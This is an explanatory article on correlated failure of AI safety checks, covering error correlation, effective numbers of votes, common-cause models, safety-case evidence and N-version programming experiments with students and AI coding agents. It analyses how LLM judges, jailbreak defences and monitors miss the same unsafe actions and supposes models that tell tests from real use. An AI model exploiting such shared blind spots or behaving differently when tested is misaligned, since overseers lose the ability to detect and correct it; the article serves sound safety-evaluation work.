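# Correlated failure of AI safety checks: how shared models, data, reviewers and proxy measures make many checks fail together

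## What does it mean for safety checks to be independent?

In AI safety, correlated failure is the tendency of several tests, monitors or reviews to miss the same unsafe cases. Developers usually combine several safeguards, hoping that one will stop what another misses. They test a model before release, pay outsiders to attack it, and add filters and monitors once people are using it. How much protection this provides depends on whether the safeguards fail on different cases or on the same ones.

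If 1,000 unsafe systems go through three checks that each miss 10% of unsafe systems, the first check misses 100. If the checks' misses are unrelated, the second misses 10 of those 100 and the third misses one of those 10, so the combined miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. But the second check could instead miss 50 of the 100 systems that the first missed and 50 of the 900 that it caught. Its overall miss rate would still be 10%, and testing it alone would not reveal a difference, but 50 unsafe systems would get past both checks. A third check that missed half of those would leave 25, or 2.5% of the original 1,000. If all three checks missed the same 100 systems, the combined miss rate would be 10%, the same as for one check alone.

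The gap between independent and correlated failure widens as more checks are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes all layering as resting on the arithmetical claim that the combined miss rate is the product of the individual miss rates, and includes the complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

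*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) looks at patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test flagged nine of the ten patients who had cancer. A second test, equally good and independent of the first, should have raised the share caught at least once to 99%, but it stayed at 90% because the one patient missed by the first test also tested negative on the second. Ten patients are too few to establish the size of the effect (the 95% confidence interval for the 90% figure runs from about 60% to 98%). But the result is what we would expect if something about a particular patient, such as a tumour that bleeds little, makes the test miss the cancer every time.

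### The basic terms

A *check* is any test, monitor, review or study meant to reveal that an AI system is unsafe. The case it examines may be a whole model, a single answer, or one action by an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own). A *miss* occurs when a check fails to flag an unsafe case, and a *false alarm* occurs when it flags a safe one. The *joint miss rate* is the share of unsafe cases that every check in a set misses. In the three versions of the example above, it is 0.1%, 2.5% and 10%.

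In some checks, people read an AI system's outputs. Others use an *LLM judge*, a large language model that grades or classifies those outputs. Both kinds of check often can't measure the relevant safety property directly. For example, nobody can directly measure whether a model would deceive its operators in a situation that has never arisen, so evaluators may count how often it lies in staged scenarios. That count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the safety property.

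Developers can gather the results into a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The format comes from older industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to British nuclear power in 1965.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Nuclear engineering also has the most explicit rules for *defence in depth*, the best-known doctrine of layered safety. Defence in depth means placing several protections between a hazard and the people it could hurt, so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency's principle, restated in its *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), makes independence part of the definition by calling for "consecutive and independent levels of protection", all of which would have to fail before harm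 occurred. AI developers have adopted the doctrine, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes its usual form as a model with safety training, plus input filters, output filters and further monitors.

The standard picture of this idea comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compared defensive layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from the decisions of designers, builders and managers. They can lie dormant for years and create long-lasting holes,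 such as an alarm that nobody trusts.

The glossary entry *Swiss Cheese Model*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns against assuming that the holes in the slices are scattered at random. Its example is surgery on the wrong side of the body. Three precautions guard against this: correct labelling of the X-ray, a mark that the surgeon makes on the patient at their first meeting, and a second look at the record in the operating room. A single emergency can make all three fail at once. The technician may hurry and hang the film backwards, the patient may be unconscious when the surgeon arrives, and nobody may have time for the second look.

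Engineers use the term *common cause* for a single fault, component or false assumption that makes several protections fail. The 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant is the textbook example. The plant's first three levels of protection were equipment for reliable normal operation, equipment to return the plant to a safe state after a disturbance, and safety systems to manage an accident. According to the IAEA Director General's 2015 report on the accident, the designers had judged the tsunami hazard mainly from historical records, and the design did not fully address flooding. One flood disabled equipment at all three levels. It also left the plant in a condition the design had not anticipated, so the fourth level's means of limiting a severe accident were unavailable too. Counting the levels would not have revealed this weakness, because they all relied on the same assumption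 about the tsunami hazard.

Safety layers around language models also make correlated errors. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on seven defences of one model against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. The experimenters could measure the correlation between errors for fifteen pairs of defences, and all fifteen values were between 0.30 and 0.75, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. More attacks got past the whole set than multiplying the individual miss rates would predict. Almost all of the association disappeared when the experimenters compared only attacks of similar difficulty. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the defences shared a weakness or some attacks were hard for any defence, but the system's user faces the same joint miss rate either way.

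### Conditional independence

In probability theory, two events are independent if learning whether one happened does not change the probability of the other. The results of good safety checks should not be independent in this sense, because they all depend on whether the system is safe. If one competent check flags a system, the system is probably unsafe, so a second competent check will probably flag it too.

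The right requirement is *conditional independence*: once the truth about a case is known, one check's result says nothing more about another's. For two checks A and B and an unsafe case, this means

P(A and B both miss | unsafe) = P(A misses | unsafe) × P(B misses | unsafe),

where the bar reads "given that the case is". An equivalent form is P(B misses | A misses, unsafe) = P(B misses | unsafe): among unsafe cases, B does no worse on those that A missed than on the rest. The same equations have to hold for false alarms among safe cases, and the two halves can come apart. In the bowel cancer data the correlation between the repeated tests was 0.67 among patients with cancer and 0.48 among those without.

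*Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* (Salinas and Stanford, 2024) illustrates the difference between conditional and ordinary independence with a dog. Carol is more likely to be at home after six in the evening than before, and her dog barks mostly when she is out. The hour and the barking are therefore related, and barking after six has a probability of 0.15 instead of the 0.20 that ordinary independence would give. But if we already know whether Carol is at home, knowing the time doesn't help us predict the barking. In this analogy, the hour and the barking correspond to two safety checks, and whether Carol is at home corresponds to the true state of the AI system.

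Testing checks in pairs is not enough to show that three or more are independent. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of unsafe cases and each pair jointly misses 1%, as independence predicts. If every pair misses the same 1%, all three checks miss those cases together, which is ten times the 0.1% expected if the three were independent.

The definition also shows why the rate at which two checks agree does not establish whether they are independent. Suppose two checks are each wrong on 5% of cases and their errors are unrelated. They agree on 90.5% of cases, nearly always because both are right, and they are both wrong on 0.25%. If two worse checks, each wrong on 10% of cases, also agree on 90.5%, they must both be wrong on 5.25%, twenty-one times as often. To tell the pairs apart, someone has to know the right answers and measure how often both checks are wrong.

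### Separate organisations and separate errors

Errors are hard to observe, so standards tend to require that different people do the checking, which is easier to verify. IEEE 1012, a widely used software standard, calls for verifiers who are technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. One good reason for this is that a verifier with no stake in the launch date has less reason to ignore problems. But organisational independence, which concerns employers and budgets, does not guarantee that errors are independent.

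Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes how organisationally separate companies can still make the same errors when generative models do the work. For example, one company may write software with a language model, and a second company, with its own staff, management and funding, may review that software with the same model under licence. This arrangement meets the standard, but the model tends to accept the same flawed patterns it tends to produce. Changing the vendor helps only partly, because models from different vendors learn from overlapping public text and code.

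The reverse is also possible. A single team can write code with a language model and then run a formal proof tool, which establishes mathematically that the code meets a written specification. The check is not organisationally independent, but the tool does not share the model's tendencies, so it won't necessarily miss the errors the model makes. Ghanem limits this benefit to the kinds of fault the tool covers. If the specification is wrong, the code and the proof will both conform to it. Ghanem also notes that measurements exist for pairs of AI-written programs and for models that judge other models, but that it is still a hypothesis that building, defending and attacking software all fail together when they rest on one model.

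Two medical tests for the same disease can share false positives if they rest on a similar biological principle, as *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnosing the parasitic infection schistosomiasis, points out. If both tests respond to blood in the urine, an uninfected patient who is bleeding for another reason may test positive on both, even if the samples go to different laboratories. Tests based on different principles are more likely to be independent, though they are not always. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly calls for AI safeguards in layers with partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or learned component cannot defeat them all.

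Independence is a relation between two or more checks on a given population of cases. A reviewer may be independent of one model but closely correlated with another. Reviewers can also lose their independence during the work. A person who reads an LLM judge's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on that judge, even if a separate organization employs them.

### Layers that must all fail, and evidence for one judgement

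The damage from shared errors depends on how the checks are used. In a chain of filters where any one flag blocks an output, a harmful output gets through only if every filter misses it. Correlated misses raise the rate at which this happens above the product of the filters' individual miss rates. Adding a filter may not help, but it cannot let more harmful outputs through as long as the others work as before. Correlated false alarms are an advantage in such a chain, because they fall on the same safe outputs and so block fewer of them in total. In the bowel cancer study, at least one of the two tests wrongly flagged 13.6% of healthy patients. If the tests had been independent, the figure would have been 18.9%.

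A safety case combines the results of several checks into one judgement about a system before release, and shared errors can make that judgement too confident. Suppose an evaluator starts by assuming a 20% chance that a system is unsafe, which is odds of 4 to 1 that it is safe. Each of three checks passes 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, so a pass is nine times as likely from a safe system. If the results are conditionally independent, the evaluator may multiply the odds by nine for each pass, as Salinas and Stanford set out. Three passes give 4 × 9 × 9 × 9, or 2,916 to 1, and the chance that the system is unsafe falls to about 0.03%. If the three checks always give the same result, only the first pass adds evidence. The odds are then 36 to 1, and the chance that the system is unsafe is 2.7%, about eighty times the figure the evaluator would get by assuming independence.

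Adding checks can make a judgement worse if they duplicate an existing one. Three independent checks that each err 10% of the time, combined by majority vote, give the wrong answer in 2.8% of cases. If two exact copies of one check are added, the three identical checks always form a majority of the five votes, so the error rate rises to 10%.

### Where shared errors come from

Correlated failures in AI safety work have at least four common causes. One language model may generate both a piece of research and the checks on it, and make the same mistake in both. Several evaluations may use the same dataset, so a wrong label or a missing type of case distorts all their results. Reviewers with the same training, briefing or AI assistant may overlook the same flaw. Many different tests may measure the same proxy, so a system can pass them all without having the property the proxy stands for.

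## How much protection is lost when checks share errors?

How much protection is lost depends on how strongly the checks' misses are correlated. The usual measure is the *error correlation*, φ (phi). To compute it for two checks, an evaluator takes a set of unsafe cases, scores each check 1 for every case it misses and 0 for every case it catches, and calculates the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two sets of scores. A φ of 0 means the misses are unrelated, as conditional independence requires, and a φ of 1 means the two checks miss exactly the same cases.

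### The joint miss rate of two checks

Suppose the first check misses a share p₁ of unsafe cases and the second a share p₂. If we multiply the two scores for each case, the result is 1 only where both checks miss, so the average of these products is the joint miss rate. Subtracting p₁p₂, the rate that independence predicts, leaves the covariance of the scores. A score that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

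φ = (joint miss rate − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)),

which rearranges to

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

If two checks each miss 10% of unsafe cases and their errors have a correlation of φ = 0.4, both miss the same case with probability 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046. The pair therefore misses 4.6% of unsafe cases, compared with 1% if the errors were independent. Out of 1,000 unsafe cases, the first check misses 100 and the second misses 46 of those, while an independent second check would miss 10.

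More accurate checks lose proportionally more protection when their errors are correlated. If each check misses only 1%, the same φ gives a joint miss rate of 0.41%, about 41 times the 0.01% expected if the checks were independent. When two checks have the same low miss rate p, their joint miss rate is close to φ × p. Reducing both miss rates by a factor of ten therefore reduces the joint rate by a factor of only about eleven, rather than the hundred expected for independent checks.

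A φ of 0.4 is realistic for some AI safeguards. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* reports two LLM judges that each missed 10.5% of 560 agent actions they should have stopped. Both judges missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. This corresponds to a φ of about 0.43.

When two checks have different miss rates, one can add nothing to the other even though φ is well below 1. If the first misses 1% of unsafe cases and the second misses 10%, φ cannot exceed 0.30, because the second must miss many cases that the first catches. φ reaches that maximum when the second check misses every case the first misses, and so adds no protection. In general, the maximum is √(p₁(1−p₂)/(p₂(1−p₁))), where p₁ is the smaller miss rate, and it makes sense to compare φ with this maximum. φ can also be negative, when checks tend to miss different cases.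 Two checks that each miss 10% of unsafe cases and never miss the same one have a φ of −0.11 and a joint miss rate of zero.

### The effective number of votes

When a panel of reviewers or LLM judges votes, we may want to know how many independent votes would do as well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, answers this for LLM judges with a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

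effective number = k / (1 + (k−1)φ),

where k is the number of votes and φ is now the average error correlation over all pairs.

The formula comes from comparing the variance of the average vote when votes are independent and when they are correlated. If each vote's error has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. The average of k votes with correlation φ has variance v(1 + (k−1)φ)/k. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number.

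With φ = 0.4, two votes are worth 1.43 independent ones and ten are worth 2.2. The tenth vote adds only 0.03. A hundred votes are worth 2.46, and no panel can exceed 1/φ, or 2.5. This limit exists because averaging more votes cancels the errors unique to each vote but not the errors they share. Kohli's panel of nine models had an average φ of 0.39 and was worth about 2.2 votes.

Decision theorists have known about this ceiling for decades. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources estimating the same unknown quantity is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They found that the value of each further source can fall very quickly, and that even an unlimited supply may be worth considerably less than perfect information. In *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*,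 Jacobs (1995) obtained a similar equivalence for experts who state probabilities, though in some cases the analysis gives only upper and lower bounds on the equivalent number.

Kish's formula describes the average of a set of votes, and it can mislead when applied to a chain of filters. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* uses a different effective number for filters, which is the number of independent layers, each with the geometric mean of the set's miss rates, that would produce the joint miss rate found in the experiment. It equals the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of that mean. By this measure, two filters that each miss 10%, with φ = 0.4, are worth 1.34 layers. If each misses 1%, with the same φ, they are worth 1.20. Kish's formula gives 1.43 for both pairs because it does not depend on the miss rates.

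Kish's formula can also undervalue a set of checks when some pairs are more correlated than others. Suppose three of four checks are exact copies and the fourth is independent of them. The average φ over the six pairs is 0.5, so the formula gives 1.6 independent votes, but an evaluator who discarded two of the copies would have two. The formula gives the lower figure because it counts the copied opinion three times. Kohli tests for unevenness by calculating a second figure, k divided by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. That eigenvalue ranges from 1, if no errors are correlated, to k, if all of them coincide. For the four checks the second figure is 1.33, clearly different from 1.6. For Kohli's nine judges the two figures were 2.16 and 2.18, so unevenness made little difference.

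### Dependence that pairs do not reveal

Both φ and Kish's formula look at checks two at a time, and this can hide dependence in a larger set. The standard example, usually credited to the mathematician Sergei Bernstein, translates easily into safety checks. Checks A and B each fail on half of all unsafe cases, independently of each other. Check C fails exactly when A and B agree, whether they both fail or both work. That leaves four equally likely outcomes:

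| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | fails |
| fails | works | works |
| works | fails | works |
| works | works | fails |

Checks A, B and C each fail half the time, and each pair fails together in 1/4 of cases, as independence predicts. Every pair therefore has a φ of 0, and Kish's formula gives three effective votes. Yet all three checks fail together in 1/4 of cases, twice the 1/8 expected from three independent checks.

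Dependence between checks can help or hurt, depending on how their results are combined. If checks A and B each fail half the time, independently of each other, and C fails exactly when A and B both fail or both succeed, then all three fail together in a quarter of cases. That is twice the rate for three independent checks, so a chain of filters misses twice as much. A majority vote does better than it would with independent checks, because two or more checks fail in only a quarter of cases instead of half. If C instead failed exactly when only one of A and B failed, the three would never all fail together, but the majority would be wrong in three quarters of cases. Any two checks fail together equally often in both versions.

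Pairwise figures are just as incomplete at ordinary miss rates as they are in the contrived case of check C. If three checks each miss 10% of unsafe cases, with φ = 0.4 for every pair, then each pair jointly misses 4.6%. The third check might miss all the cases that the first two both missed, or it might catch all of them and share other misses with each separately. The joint miss rate of all three can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 4.6%, and finding it requires counting the cases that all three miss.

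### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often model shared failures for a whole set of components at once, most commonly with the *beta-factor model*, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, explains the model for redundant channels, which are components that do the same safety job side by side. For example, two pressure sensors can each break down alone, but both fail if solids plug the pipe connection they share or if someone miscalibrates them in the same way. The model assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from common causes that disable every channel, and that the rest are independent.

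If each of two channels fails with probability p, then approximately

joint failure rate = βp + ((1−β)p)².

With p = 1% and β = 10%, the first term is 0.1% and the second is 0.008%, so the probability of joint failure is about 0.11%. If the channels failed independently, it would be 0.01%. Common causes account for a tenth of each channel's failures but more than nine tenths of the joint failures.

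Extra channels shrink only the second term. A third channel lowers the joint rate from 0.108% to 0.100%, and more channels lower it almost no further, because the rate cannot fall below βp. Rausand and Lundteigen find the same common-cause term in a system of two channels where either one is enough and in a system of three where two must work. The term is the same because the model assumes that a common cause disables every channel, which is too pessimistic for causes that affect only some of them. Later models, such as the alpha-factor model, add parameters for these partial failures.

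Engineers often have too few joint failures to estimate β from data, so they use checklists. The one in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has 37 questions about matters such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training. The answers give a β of 0.5% to 5% for the units that process signals, and 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen note the criticism that the scores seem somewhat arbitrary and are not explained in the standard.

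When failures are rare, β and φ are nearly equal (in the 1% example, φ is 0.099). The two LLM judges that jointly missed 5.2% of cases correspond to a β of about 46%, far above any value in the IEC checklist. The comparison is loose, since the checklist concerns hardware that breaks down over time, and the judges may have missed the same actions because those actions were hard to classify. But it suggests that an AI developer should not take a β of a few per cent from engineering practice.

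Even an unlikely shared fault can become the main risk when checks are otherwise very reliable. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) examines the Rabin–Miller test, which cryptographic software uses to decide whether a large number is prime. A single run wrongly accepts a non-prime number at most a quarter of the time. If the runs failed independently, 64 of them would meet a common security target of 2⁻¹²⁸. But every run uses the same code in the same computer memory. Gunn and colleagues assume that this code contains at least one bit which, if flipped, would make the test accept every number. From data on memory errors, they estimate the chance of that flip at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month. By the twenty-first run this is the larger risk, and further runs cannot reduce it. After 64 runs, the chance of accepting a non-prime number is still more than 2⁸⁰ times the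 target. Error-correcting memory removes most of this risk because it acts on the shared cause.

### How a shared assumption limits evidence

Evidence for a safety case has a similar ceiling. Suppose an evaluator initially puts the chance that a model is unsafe at 20%, which gives odds of 4 to 1 that it is safe. Ten studies then give favourable results, each with a *likelihood ratio* of 3, meaning a safe model is three times as likely as an unsafe one to produce the result. If the studies are conditionally independent, their ratios multiply to 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The odds that the model is safe rise to about 236,000 to 1, and the chance it is unsafe falls to about 4 in a million.

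Now suppose all ten studies assume that the model cannot tell a test from real use. The evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that this is false, in which case an unsafe model would pass every study as easily as a safe one. An unsafe model can pass all ten either because the assumption is false or because the tests are valid and it gets lucky ten times. It is therefore 0.1 + 0.9/59,049 times as likely as a safe model to pass them all, which is barely more than 0.1. The total likelihood ratio is about 10 instead of 59,049, so the odds that the model is safe are about 40 to 1, and the chance that it is unsafe is about 2.4%.

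| Favourable studies | Chance of an unsafe model if the studies are independent | Chance if they share the doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 0.92% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |

Together, the ten studies provide slightly more evidence than two independent ones. The total likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the chance that the assumption is false, however many studies the evaluator adds. An eleventh study would lower the 2.4% chance that the model is unsafe by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Investigating the assumption would lower it much more. If that work reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the chance that the model is unsafe would fall to 0.25%.

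The example is extreme because it treats the studies as useless if the assumption is false, when a false assumption might only weaken them. If each study still had a likelihood ratio of 1.2 when the assumption was false, ten of them would leave a 0.4% chance that the model is unsafe. More studies would keep lowering that chance slowly, with no fixed limit. But 0.4% is still nearly a thousand times what the chance would be if the studies were independent.

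A run of favourable results is also some evidence that the shared assumption is false, since a false assumption makes such a run more likely. In the ten-study example, the chance that the assumption is false rises from 10% to about 12%. This effect can be strong enough that more agreement lowers confidence in the conclusion, as Gunn and colleagues show for police line-ups. In their model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. One line-up in a hundred is biased, for example because only the suspect fits the description, and witnesses then pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three witnesses have all picked the suspect. It then declines as more witnesses agree, because a long unanimous run is more typical of a biased line-up than of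 a fair one.

Gunn and colleagues treat each line-up as either fair or badly biased, and allowing for a range of milder biases would change the curve. Confidence also declines only if the hidden fault produces agreement more reliably than the truth does. In the ten-study example, an unsafe model passes just as often as a safe one when the assumption is false, so confidence levels off instead of falling.

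### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply this reasoning to scientific reports that put the risk of a catastrophe at almost zero. Such a report gives the probability of catastrophe on the condition that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

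Suppose a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which is nearly all of the total risk and a thousand times the report's figure.

One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a statistical model of biomedical papers, that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received the scrutiny that leading ones do. They also discuss the safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The analysis took around 30 steps to conclude that the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. If each step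 had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one error.

Five years after the collider started running, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument for its safety. The argument relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies have survived natural bombardment by cosmic rays. But no one could observe the destruction of their own planet afterward, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The corrected analysis gave an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the formula includes P(X | not A) as well as the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues consider P(X | not A) the hardest term to estimate.

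In the ten-study example, that term is 12% of 20%, or 2.4%, as before. After ten favourable results, there is a 12% chance that the shared assumption is false. If it is false, the studies provide no evidence about the model, so the chance that the model is unsafe stays at 20%. The case where the assumption is true adds only 4 in a million to the total.

Doubt about an argument raises the total risk when the original estimate is very low. If a report puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any probability we might assign in the event of a flaw will be higher. For moderate estimates, doubt could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues also consider that their own reasoning may be mistaken, but even a reader who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should raise one in a billion to about one in ten million.

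According to Ord and colleagues, a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument fails, even though it may itself be flawed. They point to a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider that gives three arguments against danger from microscopic black holes. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would quickly decay. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, which a dangerous one would have to do. If that were wrong too, the observed lifespans of dense stars would limit how fast a black hole could grow.

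The benefit of a second argument also depends on φ. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If φ is 0.4, the chance is about one in 2,500, so the second argument removes only 60% of the original doubt.

### What a correlated check still adds

Correlated checks can still add protection. In the first example, adding a second check cut the share of unsafe cases that got through from 10% to 4.6%, even with a φ of 0.4. In a chain where any one check can block an output, a new check lowers the joint miss rate whenever it catches something that all the others missed. The ten studies that shared a doubtful assumption also reduced the chance of an unsafe model from 20% to 2.4%, though it would be wrong to report that chance as 4 in a million.

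A check's own miss rate poorly predicts how many more unsafe actions it will catch when added to other checks. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* tested this by adding another layer to each possible trio of four LLM judges and counting how many of the 560 unsafe actions the trio missed but the new layer caught. A set of fixed rules that missed 13.9% of unsafe actions on its own caught between 17 and 28 more, depending on the trio. A fourth judge with a similar miss rate of 13.3% caught between 0 and 13 more. These figures count an action as caught only if the layer blocked it outright. If sending an action to a human reviewer also counts, the rules' advantage shrinks. They then caught 31 more actions in total across the four trios, compared with 21 for a fourth judge.

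Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the larger set caught no more of the unsafe actions that a trio of judges had missed. A crude blocklist of 50 text patterns missed 86% of the unsafe actions on its own, yet it caught two or three that each trio had missed.

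## Why do separately built checks fail on the same cases?

Checks can miss the same cases even when their builders never meet and share no components. The best evidence comes from research on *N-version programming*, a method in which several teams separately write the same program and a vote among the versions decides each answer. A version that gives a wrong answer corresponds to a check that misses an unsafe case.

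### Programs that vote

Engineers have long protected hardware with spare components that take over when others break. Spare copies of a program don't protect against its bugs, because every copy fails on the same inputs. In the late 1970s the computer scientists Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis therefore proposed that separate teams write different programs from one specification. If three versions each failed independently on one input in 1,000, two or more would fail together on about three inputs in a million.

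Knight and Leveson (1986) recount in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that advocates of the method hoped for large savings. They thought each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, and one suggestion was to buy the software by mail order from hobbyists. They also thought testers could run two versions on huge numbers of inputs and treat every agreement as correct, without working out the right answers.

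Some safety systems relied on pairs of programs. Two separate programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and Swedish State Railways used a pair near Gothenburg that turned the signals red whenever the two programs disagreed. Disagreement was safe in both systems, so the remaining danger was that both programs would make the same mistake at once.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

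John Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections, evaluate fifteen mostly geometric conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. One condition was whether a set of reflections would fit inside a circle of a given radius.

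The students were graduates or advanced undergraduates, and most had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. They all worked from the same specification, which the experimenters had revised after problems in an earlier study. They could consult textbooks but were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program, because a single set might have removed the faults the programs shared.

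They ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the reference. Individually, the versions were very reliable. 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million.

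Knight and Leveson used each version's failure rate to calculate how often two or more versions would fail on the same input if they failed independently. Their figures imply about 127 such inputs. They found 1,255, including two on which eight versions failed together. The difference is about 100 standard deviations (z = 100.51), and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

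The common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so a shared education at one university doesn't explain the result. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, so the Irvine program would have added nothing as a backup. For that pair φ is 0.59, the highest value their failure rates allow.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. Faults confined to one program were often slips, such as a wrong array index that caused 1,297 failures. Shared faults tended to be subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer when a computer rounds. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot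 that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task they had found hardest, and the answers were "surprisingly similar". The researchers suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggested that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. They did not think the specification caused the shared faults.

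### The dispute over the results

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, rejected the result, arguing that Knight and Leveson had used a casual classroom process instead of proper N-version programming, and that their own experiments at UCLA had come out differently. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that they had followed the published method. Their versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly, though Kelly's inputs may have been chosen to be difficult.

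The more important disagreement was about what to count. The UCLA researchers reported that their versions contained very few identical faults, but a vote fails when several versions are wrong on the same input, even if their faults differ. Many of the coincident failures in the 1986 experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the main UCLA study had tested for independence. Kelly and other researchers did test for it in a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, and they also rejected independence.

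Knight and Leveson concluded only that failures were not independent for this program, and that anyone calculating the reliability of a critical system should not assume independence. The critics were also wrong to treat this as a rejection of all N-version programming. Voting among three versions cut the average failure rate from 0.07% for a single version to 0.004%. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

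### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs. They used 23 models through five agent systems and asked each model for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. When these 48 programs were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if their failures had been independent.

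Most of the failing programs made the same geometry mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger when the points are nearly in line. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several vendors' models. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

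Ron and colleagues then simulated a vote for every possible group of three programs, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Voting was most effective against faults that only one program had. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst group of three failed on 419. But voting did little about the shared mistake. In each of the three languages, there were exactly 419 inputs on which at least two programs failed, and the groups that still failed did so on an average of about 416 inputs.

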